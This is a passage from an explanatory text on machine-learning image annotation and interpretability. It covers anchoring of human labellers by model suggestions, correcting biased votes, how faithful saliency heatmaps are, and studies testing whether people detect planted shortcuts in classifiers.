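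*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for beginners. Endoscopists who trained with AI later had better quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The comparison was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

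### Relabelling four object detection datasets

A large relabelling project published in September 2026 measured both omissions and the pull of a suggested category on ordinary photographs. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four datasets that researchers use to test detectors. COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday scenes, while KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes. The work had three stages:

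1. Annotators put a point on every object that could belong to a given category, even if they weren't sure. Three people did this in turn for each image, and each later one saw the existing points and added whatever was missing.
2. An annotator drew a box around the object at each point. Another then checked the box and could correct it.
3. At least 11 annotators looked at each box. The screen proposed the category from the first stage, and they could accept it, choose another or answer "can't solve". Their votes together form a soft label, such as 80% car and 20% van.

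The first stage deals with omissions directly, because the annotator's whole task is to look for objects that nobody has marked yet.

Afterwards, experts searched a sample of 500 or 600 images per dataset for objects missing from the old and new labels.

| Dataset | Change in number of objects | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing after relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
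| COCO | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Some of the added objects had been left out of the original labels deliberately. KITTI's creators did not label objects in regions they had marked as "don't care", and about 72% of the missing boxes in the training images were in such regions. COCO allows a single box around a crowd, whereas Penquitt and colleagues labelled each member separately. This difference may also explain why the COCO figures are inconsistent. A fall in missing objects from 13.1% to 6.1% would add only about 8% more objects, not 40%, so the experts probably counted crowded scenes differently.

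The new labels were more complete, but their categories were no more accurate. Experts found clearly wrong categories in about 1% to 4% of objects in both the old and new labels, with no significant difference.

People also found different errors when they could see the existing labels. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the original boxes and only added boxes for objects that had none. For the validation images, annotators labelled everything from scratch. Comparing the new labels with the originals showed about 2 badly placed boxes per 100 original objects in the training images and about 12 per 100 in the validation images. The two sets contain different images, but the main reason for the gap is surely that annotators were not asked to redraw boxes in the training images.

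To measure the pull of the proposed category, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 people name 1,000 objects from each dataset without any proposal. For COCO, they did this for each group of related categories. The table gives the average share of votes for the category that the original screen had proposed:

| Objects | Without a proposal | With the proposal | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
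| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

Suggested labels influence reviewers strongly for kitchen items, where a cup can look like a bowl, and weakly or not at all for people and for the KITTI dataset. A project therefore can't use another dataset to estimate how large the effect will be in its own.

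The proposal may not explain the whole difference, because the task without proposals also mixed all the categories together, while the ordinary task could show the same category, such as "car", many times in a row. Also, not every extra vote for the proposed category is an error. Someone who can't make out a grey shape on a kitchen counter may recognise it as a bowl after seeing "bowl" proposed.

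### Correcting the votes for the pull

If a suggestion attracts extra votes by a predictable amount, a program can subtract them afterwards. Schmarje and colleagues developed a method for this called CleverLabel. They noticed that the share of people who accept a suggested category, A, rises almost in a straight line with the share who would choose it unaided, P:

A = δ + (m − δ) × P

Here δ, the offset, is the chance that a reviewer accepts a category that nobody would have chosen unaided, and m is the chance of accepting one that everybody would have chosen. Solving for P gives the correction:

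P = (A − δ) ÷ (m − δ)

The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. It then divides the remaining share, 1 − P, among the other categories in proportion to the votes of the people who rejected the suggestion. By default, Schmarje and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and m = 0.99.

Suppose 20 people review a mole for which the model has suggested the label "irregular". Sixteen accept it, three choose "regular" and one chooses "can't tell". Then A is 0.80, and the corrected share for "irregular" is (0.80 − 0.10) ÷ (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.79. Of the remaining 0.21, "regular" gets three quarters, or 0.16, and "can't tell" gets 0.05.

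That is a tiny change, and the default offset may well be too low. In the user study that Schmarje and colleagues analysed, the offset was about 10% for CIFAR-10H, 22% for pictures of turkeys, 36% for mouse bone and 58% for plankton. They suggest that people are more willing to accept an unlikely suggestion when the image is poor.

A project can estimate its own offset if some people have labelled a sample without suggestions. Rearranging the first formula gives

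δ = (A − m × P) ÷ (1 − P)

If 70% of unaided answers in the sample were "irregular" and 80% of reviewers accepted "irregular" as a suggestion on the same images, δ is (0.80 − 0.693) ÷ 0.30, or about 0.36. The choice of offset matters most for doubtful images. When half the reviewers accept a suggestion, the corrected share is 45% with the default offset but only about 23% with an offset of 0.36.

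In the user study, suggestions increased the share of votes for the suggested category by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. CleverLabel removed 65% of this increase for turkeys and 46% for CIFAR-10H, but only 23% for mouse bone and 20% for plankton. The real offset was furthest above the default of 0.1 for mouse bone and plankton, which probably helps explain why CleverLabel removed less of the increase there.

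The full method also includes blending, which mixes the corrected shares, weighted at 75%, with the typical pattern of confusion for the leading category. Blending helps most when there are few votes per image, while the correction itself begins to help at around 20 votes per image. With only 11 votes, one person's answer moves A by nine points.

Penquitt and colleagues chose a correction separately for each dataset. A simpler version worked best for Pascal VOC and kitchen items. It multiplies the proposed category's share by a fixed factor and then rescales all the shares to add up to 1, so a unanimous vote stays unanimous. With a factor of 0.5, the 80% for the mole above becomes 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%.

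These corrections reduced the pull from 7.0 to 3.2 points for Pascal VOC and from 16.8 to 7.2 for kitchen items. For Cityscapes, they reduced it only from 6.1 to 5.5. Schmarje took part in both projects, so neither is an independent test of the other.

Correction cannot recover an object that nobody marked, or show which of the 16 people who accepted "irregular" would have chosen something else. It also needs several votes per image, so a dermatologist who reviews each photograph alone cannot use it and has to prevent the problem instead.

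As a rough rule, Schmarje and colleagues advise against using suggestions in a project that can't accept any bias, unless the suggestions make labelling at least about three times as fast. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggestions made labelling about twice as fast, so by this rule a similar project that needs unbiased votes should do without them.

### Why agreement between reviewers can mislead

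Projects often have two people label the same images and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. That makes some sense if they work independently, because they are unlikely to make the same random mistake. But if both see the same suggestion, they may agree because both accepted it. Beck and colleagues warn that studies which judge pre-annotation by agreement may therefore overestimate its quality.

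The second reviewer in the invented example had a final error of 6.9%. Suppose another reviewer has the same error rates and overlooks the same 60 wrong suggestions, but mistakenly changes right ones independently of the second reviewer. With only two categories to choose from, their final labels match for all 100 wrong suggestions and about 882 of the 900 right ones.

| How two people label the images | Error of each | Agreement |
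| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, with independent errors | 6.0% | 88.7% |
| Reviewing the same suggestions, with the same oversights | 6.9% | 98.2% |

Agreement rises by almost ten percentage points even though the labels get worse. Real reviewers won't miss exactly the same errors, but even if they missed errors independently, they would agree on about 93% of the images, which is still more than the unaided pair.

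Agreement is more informative if the two people see different suggestions or one of them sees none. The project can also measure agreement only on the images where at least one person changed the label. In the example, the two reviewers would agree on 40 of about 58 such images, or 69%, which is much lower than their agreement across all the images.

### Safeguards

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have the reviewer label the image before seeing the model's suggestion. If her label differs from the suggestion, she has a reason to look again. The software should save both her first and final answers, because she may still switch to a wrong suggestion. Labeling first eliminates most of the time savings from suggestions, so a project may want to reserve it for rare categories, new reviewers and images where an error would have serious consequences.

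It takes less work to have people label only a random sample, perhaps 5% of the images, without suggestions. If unaided labelling takes twice as long, as in Penquitt and colleagues' project, this adds about 10% to the total time. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how much the suggestions pull people's labels and in which direction, and an expert can settle the disagreements to find out which set is better. For boxes and outlines, people should start the sample from blank images, or it won't reveal missed objects. The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to collect the first sample early, before people have grown used to the suggestions.

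A project can measure undercorrection during the review by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 wrong suggestions and the reviewer fixes 30, or 60%. If an expert confirms that the reviewer also fixed 60 of the model's real errors, the model probably made about 100, and about 40 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the number remaining could reasonably be anywhere from about 20 to 70.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the emissions experiment, reviewers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of broken rules. If a project planted only wrong digits and reviewers fixed 60 real errors, it would estimate that about 13 remained. If the real errors were broken rules, about 134 would remain. For a detector, the planted errors should include deleted boxes. The project also has to restore the correct labels on the planted items before training. Beck and colleagues propose placing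 manipulated items throughout a task, but they haven't tested whether this makes reviewers more careful.

Accepting a label and changing it should take about the same effort. A tool can offer "right" and "wrong" keys that are equally easy to press, with neither preselected, and send rejected labels to someone else for correction. Beck and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way, and doing so made Meta's SAM 3 annotators faster. People will probably object more often if objecting is easy, but in the emissions experiment they then also made more correct answers wrong. The person correcting the labels should therefore be able to restore the original. Whether anything is missing should be a separate question with its own key.

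The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's suggestions for reducing over-trust, which are to show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons, and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment didn't test these suggestions. A displayed probability helps only if it is accurate, and the model in the plaster example called a melanoma benign with 99% probability. Explanations can also mislead, because a heatmap may make a wrong output look more convincing.

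## Checking whether the display shows what the model relies on

The dermatologist's classifier labels a mole benign, and the interface shows a heatmap with a bright patch over the mole. She concludes that the model is using the mole and not the plaster beside it. Her conclusion is justified only if the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it marks the parts of the image that affect the output. The heatmap also has to be useful, meaning clear enough that a person looking through a set of heatmaps would notice a shortcut. Researchers have tested faithfulness and usefulness separately, and a display can do well on one and badly on the other.

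### What each display computes

| Display | What the software computes | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label with a score | The model's category and the probability it gives to that category | Any reason for the output |
| Gradient heatmap | How much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly | The effect of a larger change, such as removing an object |
| Grad-CAM | Which places in the network's last grid of image features raise the score | Fine detail, and what it is about a place that matters |
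| LIME | A simple formula for how the score changes as a program hides patches of the image | Effects too complicated for the formula |
| Similar training images | The training images most like this one, or with the most influence on its output | Which of their shared features matters |
| Feature visualisation | An artificial image that activates one part of the network as strongly as possible | How that part responds to ordinary photographs |
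| Named concepts | How strongly the score responds to a concept, such as "plaster", for which someone has supplied examples | Every concept that nobody has named |

The gradient heatmap is the easiest to write as a formula. If S is the model's score for a category and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the heatmap's value at that pixel is

Hᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

or the steepness of the score at the pixel's present brightness. Suppose a photograph has only two pixels, one on the plaster and one on the mole, with brightness from 0 to 1. The model computes its "benign" score as

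S = 0.9 × min(1, 2 × plaster) + 0.1 × mole

With the plaster pixel at 0.8 and the mole pixel at 0.5, the score is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. The plaster's contribution is already at its maximum, so a slight change in its brightness does not change the score, and its gradient is 0. The mole's gradient is 0.1. The heatmap therefore marks only the mole, even though setting the plaster pixel to 0 would cut the score from 0.95 to 0.05.

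Practitioners call this problem gradient saturation, and several variants of the heatmap are meant to fix it. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness doesn't help here, since 0.8 × 0 is 0. Integrated gradients works better because it adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the photograph. It gives the plaster 0.90 and the mole 0.05. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the photograph, which mainly makes the heatmap less speckled.

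Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a stack of small grids, each recording where some feature appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by that feature's effect on the category's score, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the photograph. If the grid has 7 by 7 cells and the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A plaster touching the edge of a mole may fall into the same cell as the mole.

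Two displays can highlight different parts of an image for the same model. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), researchers trained a model to associate aeroplanes with blue sky. In one example, integrated gradients marked both the aeroplane and the background, while a smoothed and squared version of the method marked the sky. Someone who saw only the first heatmap could easily have concluded that the model was recognising aeroplanes.

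Feature visualisations are artificial images that a program makes by adjusting pixels until one part of the network responds as strongly as possible. They may not resemble any photograph the model will ever receive. Somebody could build a network that processes these images differently from photographs, so that the visualisation shows a harmless pattern while the same part of the network responds to plasters in real use. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines how reliable feature visualisations are. A teacher should at least compare them with the real photographs that produce the strongest response.

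### Does the heatmap depend on what the model has learned?

A heatmap can look sensible merely because it traces the outline of whatever is in the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a way to detect this:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
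3. Continue down through the network, layer by layer, until nothing it has learned remains.
4. Compare each heatmap with the original.

A heatmap that stays the same when the network loses everything it has learned can't explain what the network learned. Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model.

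Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the map. But the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost as soon as the top layers changed, which a teacher looking only at the bright areas would have missed.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its meaningless label.

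The test result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. It may therefore point to the right object when the choice between objects is clear, even if it fails on a photograph of a single bird. Teams should run the test on their own images before rejecting a method.

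Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness because it establishes only that the heatmap depends on the weights. The gradient heatmap in the two-pixel example would change if someone changed the weights, but it still misses the plaster. Researchers sometimes read more into a pass than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and took the large changes in its heatmaps as a sign that the marked regions are what the model uses.

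### What heatmaps can't guarantee

Integrated gradients found the plaster in the two-pixel example, but it can fail in other ways. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for all methods with these two properties:

- Completeness: the values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's score for the photograph and its score for the baseline.
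- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each pixel, every pixel gets the value it would have got on its own.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties. Plain gradients don't.

The problem is easiest to see in a model that does add up separate contributions from each pixel. A complete and linear method then has to give each pixel the difference between its contribution in the photograph and its contribution in the baseline. Suppose a pixel contributes 0.2 at the baseline brightness of 0, 0.2 at its actual brightness of 0.5, and 0.9 at a brightness of 0.6. Its value on the heatmap is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although raising its brightness to 0.6 would raise the score by 0.7. A pixel can also have a high value even though small changes to it don't affect the score.

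For flexible models such as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any rule for judging a pixel from these values alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule flags a pixel when small changes to it affect the output, and specificity is the chance that it clears a pixel when they don't. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A rule that flags at least 80% of the pixels that matter can't be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of the others. Flagging 80% of pixels at random, without using the heatmap, would do equally well.

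Trained networks might behave better than the theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran an experiment. On image data, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the experiment judged single pixels, ten per image, whereas a plaster covers thousands and the dermatologist looks for a bright region. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experimental result is less discouraging for finding a large, visible shortcut than for judging single pixels.

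*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also gives a reason to work with regions. It proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features can succeed.

The integrated-gradients value compares the photograph with the black baseline. That is reasonable for estimating how the model's output would change if the plaster were black, but the dermatologist wants to know how it would change if the plaster were skin. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing such changes directly by running the model on many altered copies of the image.

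### Planting a shortcut

Despite these limits, heatmaps have exposed real shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to discover that a model's "horse" classifications depended on a source tag printed on the photographs. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues criticise heatmaps in *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), but accept that they can help with watermarks and copyright notices like this one.

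We can't tell from such successes how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because nobody can report a shortcut that went unnoticed. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to classify bone age. For other models, the planted shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

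They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They added the tag to images that the model had put in other categories and counted how many switched to the tagged category. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did for any of the planted signals. The normal model serves as a control, since a good display should look different for the two models.

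The difference was often small. The table compares heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Task and heatmap | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
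| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient heatmap came slightly closer to marking only the tag when the model ignored the tag than when it relied on it. This is probably because printed letters have sharp edges, and many networks respond to sharp edges at some stage even if the output doesn't depend on them. A researcher who tested only the model with the shortcut would have seen the tag highlighted and concluded that the method worked.

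### Can people find the shortcut?

Similarity scores don't measure what people notice, so researchers have also asked people to judge models with planted faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

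| Heatmap | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, model with a shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad results are fairly encouraging. Most people who saw the shortcut model said the heatmap didn't mark the part of the image they expected. But some still recommended the model, and across the different faults people relied mainly on the model's labels rather than the heatmaps. That is a bad sign for the plaster problem, where the model labels most photographs correctly.

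The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. It also compared heatmaps with other displays and with labels alone:

| Display | Normal, not told | Shortcut, not told | Normal, told | Shortcut, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
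| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings are again medians out of 5. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who hadn't been told about the shortcuts didn't clearly reject the faulty models, whichever display they saw. Among people who had been told, only named concepts led them to clearly reject the models. That display can give a score for "tag", so people don't have to recognise the tag from a suspicious bright patch.

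The conclusion is sound but slightly too harsh about the displays. Among participants who hadn't been told, SmoothGrad and named concepts lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point, while labels alone made no difference. These participants evidently had some doubts about the model. But a hospital could still install a model rated 3, and the rating doesn't identify what needs fixing. The influential training images were even less useful because they made people equally doubtful about both models.

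### When heatmaps help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) got a much better result for heatmaps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to predict a model's output, to test whether they had worked out its rule. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's labels and, depending on their group, one type of heatmap or none. They then predicted the model's labels for seven new images without heatmaps. The analysis included about 240 people for each of three tasks.

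| What people saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The figures are the percentage of predictions that were correct in the last round. The husky and wolf model used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM helped people a lot with this shortcut and the unrelated heatmap didn't, so Grad-CAM's benefit didn't come just from people paying more attention when they had a picture to look at. Gradient heatmaps and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the leaves, but nothing helped with the foxes.

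Colin and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the fox result, which is that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If it marks the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the model uses their length, shape or colour. Heatmaps were least useful where the marked regions of the two categories looked most alike. But the study had only three tasks, so other differences between them could account for this.

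The husky study and the studies by Adebayo and colleagues used different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The model mislabeled half of the husky and wolf images, so everyone could see that something was wrong. People also only had to predict one of two labels. A quality tester who sees mostly correct labels has no such hint and has to decide whether a strange heatmap is serious enough to reject the model.

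Colin and colleagues also compared their results with a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how far the model's score falls when the pixels a heatmap ranks highest are removed. Heatmaps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. A faithfulness score alone therefore doesn't show that a display will help a teacher.

Displays may also fail at a simpler task, helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with a total of 950 participants. When people saw one prediction of a bird species with a Grad-CAM heatmap, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. When they had to pick the correct species from four heatmaps with the names hidden, they succeeded 71.2% of the time if the model was right and 26.4% of the time if it was wrong, about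 the same as guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of belief in the model's predictions to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the studies had no group that judged the predictions without an explanation, so people might have believed the model anyway. The four-option test is stronger evidence, because its scores can be compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of a photograph with patches from the training images. People's ratings of how similar the patches looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's own similarity scores (0.06). If the model matches two wings by colour, a person may think it is comparing their shape. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for overly fine ratings and changed how these models present their reasoning. This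 criticism matters when comparing the displays, but a teacher will probably see a simplified version too.

### Shortcuts that have no place of their own

A plaster, a source tag and a snowy background each occupy their own part of the photograph, so a heatmap can mark them without marking the mole or the animal. But suppose one clinic supplies most of the photographs of benign moles, and its camera gives every photograph a yellow tint. The tint covers the mole as well as the skin, so a model that relies on it may produce a heatmap with a bright patch on the mole, which is what the dermatologist hopes to see.

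Kirchler and colleagues found this kind of problem in a smile classifier. Its heatmaps for several faces marked mainly the mouth. But when the researchers altered the photographs, darker skin pushed the output towards "not smiling" and more make-up pushed it towards "smiling", even though the mouth stayed almost the same. In some photographs, closing an open mouth hardly changed the score. These are individual cases, and the researchers couldn't always separate skin tone from lighting. They still show that a classifier can rely on irrelevant features even when its heatmap marks the relevant part of a face.

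In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, a model's reliance on a blurred background was harder to detect than its reliance on a tag or stripes. The blur was confined to one part of the image, but it is a change in texture, and a heatmap that highlights the background doesn't show that the model relies on its sharpness. Explanations based on named concepts also had difficulty detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it by name.

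Medical images contain many such shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect contrast and noise across the whole image, which a bright patch could not show clearly. It would be better to check the hospital's records of which scanner took each image.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

The dermatologist can use a suspicion to decide which heatmaps to check, just as she can when choosing images to label. If she suspects that the model relies on rulers, she can call up the photographs that contain one and look at their heatmaps for the category she thinks a ruler makes the model more likely to predict. If she has no such suspicion, she may go through dozens of heatmaps without seeing a ruler.

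When a ruler does appear, she also has to recognise it as a problem. Heatmaps usually have several bright spots, on hairs, reflections and the edges of the photograph, and most of them may not matter. If she is already thinking about rulers, she will check that one spot, but otherwise she has to decide about all of them. The comparison of tagged images above shows how easily a harmless object can light up.

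Named concepts depend even more on a person already suspecting the right signal, because somebody has to collect images of rulers before the software can calculate a score for "ruler". In the 2022 study, the scores for ordinary medical concepts looked much the same whether or not the model relied on a planted signal. Training images depend a little less on suspicion, since similar photographs may all happen to contain a ruler, but the person still has to notice it.

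It therefore makes sense to list the features the model might wrongly rely on before opening any heatmaps. The dermatologist can do this without the model, by asking each clinic about its cameras, rulers, plasters and pen marks and checking which of them appear more often with one label.

### Newer displays

Sparse autoencoders could in principle remove the need to name a shortcut in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A person or program then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If researchers applied this to the dermatologist's classifier, they might find a feature for plasters even if nobody had thought to look for one.

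It would still be hard to know whether the names given to a model's features were right. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that helps experts check such names, and point out that there is no independent answer to compare them with. In their case study, three experts used it on 16,384 features. Some features split one concept arbitrarily between them, and some respond to inputs with no clear pattern. DECODE concerns language models, so it gives no direct evidence about image models, but anyone who names an image model's features will also lack a correct answer to check against. A feature named "plaster" also shows only that the model distinguishes plasters, and a separate test is needed to measure the feature's effect on the output.

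*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the 2022 study's pessimistic findings and argues that some displays may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It measures how much a display differs between models with and without a shortcut. People need a large difference to notice anything, but a teacher normally has only one model and can't compare its heatmap with that of a copy without the shortcut.

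None of this newer work measures whether people find more shortcuts in image models, so it doesn't overturn the studies from 2020 to 2022. But those studies are several years old and mostly tested heatmaps on convolutional networks. Their results are a reason to be cautious with a new display, but finding out whether it works requires testing it.

### Testing an interface before relying on it

A project can adapt the planted-shortcut design to its own images and staff:

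1. Choose a shortcut that could plausibly occur, such as a ruler. In a second test, use one without its own place, such as a slight tint.
2. Make two copies of the training images. In one, add the ruler to most photographs of a single category. In the other, add it to the same number of photographs, spread evenly over the categories.
3. Train a model on each copy. The second model is the clean control. It has seen rulers, but they didn't help it predict the label.
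4. Add the ruler to new photographs and count how often each model's output switches to the chosen category. The switch should be common with the first model and rare with the second.
5. Recruit people like those who will use the interface. Assign each at random to one of the models, and to the full interface or a version that gives only labels. Neither they nor the person running the session should know which model they have.
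6. Show everyone the same photographs, with rulers about as common as they would be in real use. Ask whether the model relies on anything it shouldn't, and if so, what.

Naming the ruler counts as a hit if the person has the shortcut model and as a false alarm if they have the clean model. General unease doesn't count, because nobody can act on it. If people name something that nobody planted, the project should look into those answers separately, since the original photographs may contain shortcuts of their own.

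Suppose 160 people take part, 40 in each group:

| Interface | Hits | False alarms | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 6 of 40 (15%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 5 points |
| Labels and heatmaps | 24 of 40 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 25 points |

Heatmaps help people find the shortcut four times as often, but they also make them suspect the ruler more often when it is harmless. The 25-point difference is therefore a fairer measure of what the heatmaps contribute than hits alone. With 40 people per group, its 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 46 points.

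The value of an alarm also depends on how common shortcuts are. If one model in ten relies on a ruler, 100 reviews with heatmaps will produce 6 correct alarms and about 32 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms will be correct. That may be acceptable if someone can check an alarm in a few minutes by covering the ruler and running the model again, but not if each alarm leads the team to discard a model.

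A small clinic that can't recruit 160 dermatologists can have a few people judge several models each, with a different planted shortcut every time and some clean models mixed in. People who have found one planted shortcut will look harder for the next, so their first answers best indicate how well they would spot a shortcut that nobody expects. If hardly anyone finds the tint, the clinic shouldn't use the heatmaps to rule out that a model relies on differences between cameras, however many people find the ruler.

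## Making images to order for testing and training

The dermatologist suspects that a plaster beside a lesion pushes her classifier towards "benign". A heatmap might reveal this, but a more direct test is to add a plaster to a photograph, run the classifier again and see whether the output changes. This requires making new images. Those that show malignant lesions next to plasters can also go into the training set, which has none.

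### Renderers and image generators

A renderer computes a picture from a description of a scene. Somebody supplies a 3D model of each object and sets its material and position, the lights and the camera. To move a lamp, the teacher changes a few numbers and runs the program again. The labels are exact because the renderer has to work out which object each pixel shows. It can output an exact mask of each object and the distance from the camera to every visible point. Building the scene takes most of the work, and it requires 3D models that the teacher may not have. A dermatologist, for example, is unlikely to have models of several hundred moles.

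A generative model creates or edits a picture, usually from a written request. It has learned what things look like from a very large collection of images, so nobody has to build a scene. But the teacher controls only what she puts into words, and the model fills in the rest. If she asks for a mole with an irregular border, she may get one whose border she would call regular. So somebody has to check the images before using the request as a label.

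For a plaster, ordinary image editing may be enough. She can cut a plaster out of one photograph and paste it into another. The label stays correct as long as the plaster doesn't cover the lesion.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose she takes 200 photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier labels correctly, and she pastes a plaster beside each lesion. The output changes from "malignant" to "benign" for 90 of them. She then pastes a neutral patch of the same size in the same place on the original photographs. This time only 4 outputs change.

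She needs the patch because pasting a plaster also hides some skin and adds a sharp edge. If the patch had changed 85 outputs, the pasting itself would have been the likely cause of the changes. The plaster changes 86 more outputs than the patch, a difference of 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 36 to 50). The lesion, lighting and camera are the same in each pair of images, so they can't explain the difference.

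*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses the same kind of control and calls it a placebo. The method tests edits on images that have unusually high or low model scores for the category, and any large edit tends to shift such extreme scores. The placebo therefore has to be the same operation as the edit being tested, such as swapping one background for another of the same type.

The plasters may have lowered the classifier's score for "malignant" even in the 110 images it still labelled that way, for example from 0.99 to 0.60, so she should record the scores as well as the categories. If 2% of her melanoma patients wear a plaster, and real plasters have the same effect as pasted ones, the shortcut will cause her to miss about 0.9% of melanomas, not 45%.

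Changing one thing at a time can also miss the effect of a combination. For example, a hypothetical classifier adds up points and outputs "malignant" if the total is above zero. A malignant lesion adds 3 points. A plaster subtracts 2 and its absence adds 2, while a ruler adds 2 and its absence subtracts 2.

| Plaster | Ruler | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | Malignant |
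| Yes | Yes | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | Malignant |
| No | No | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | Malignant |
| Yes | No | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | Benign |

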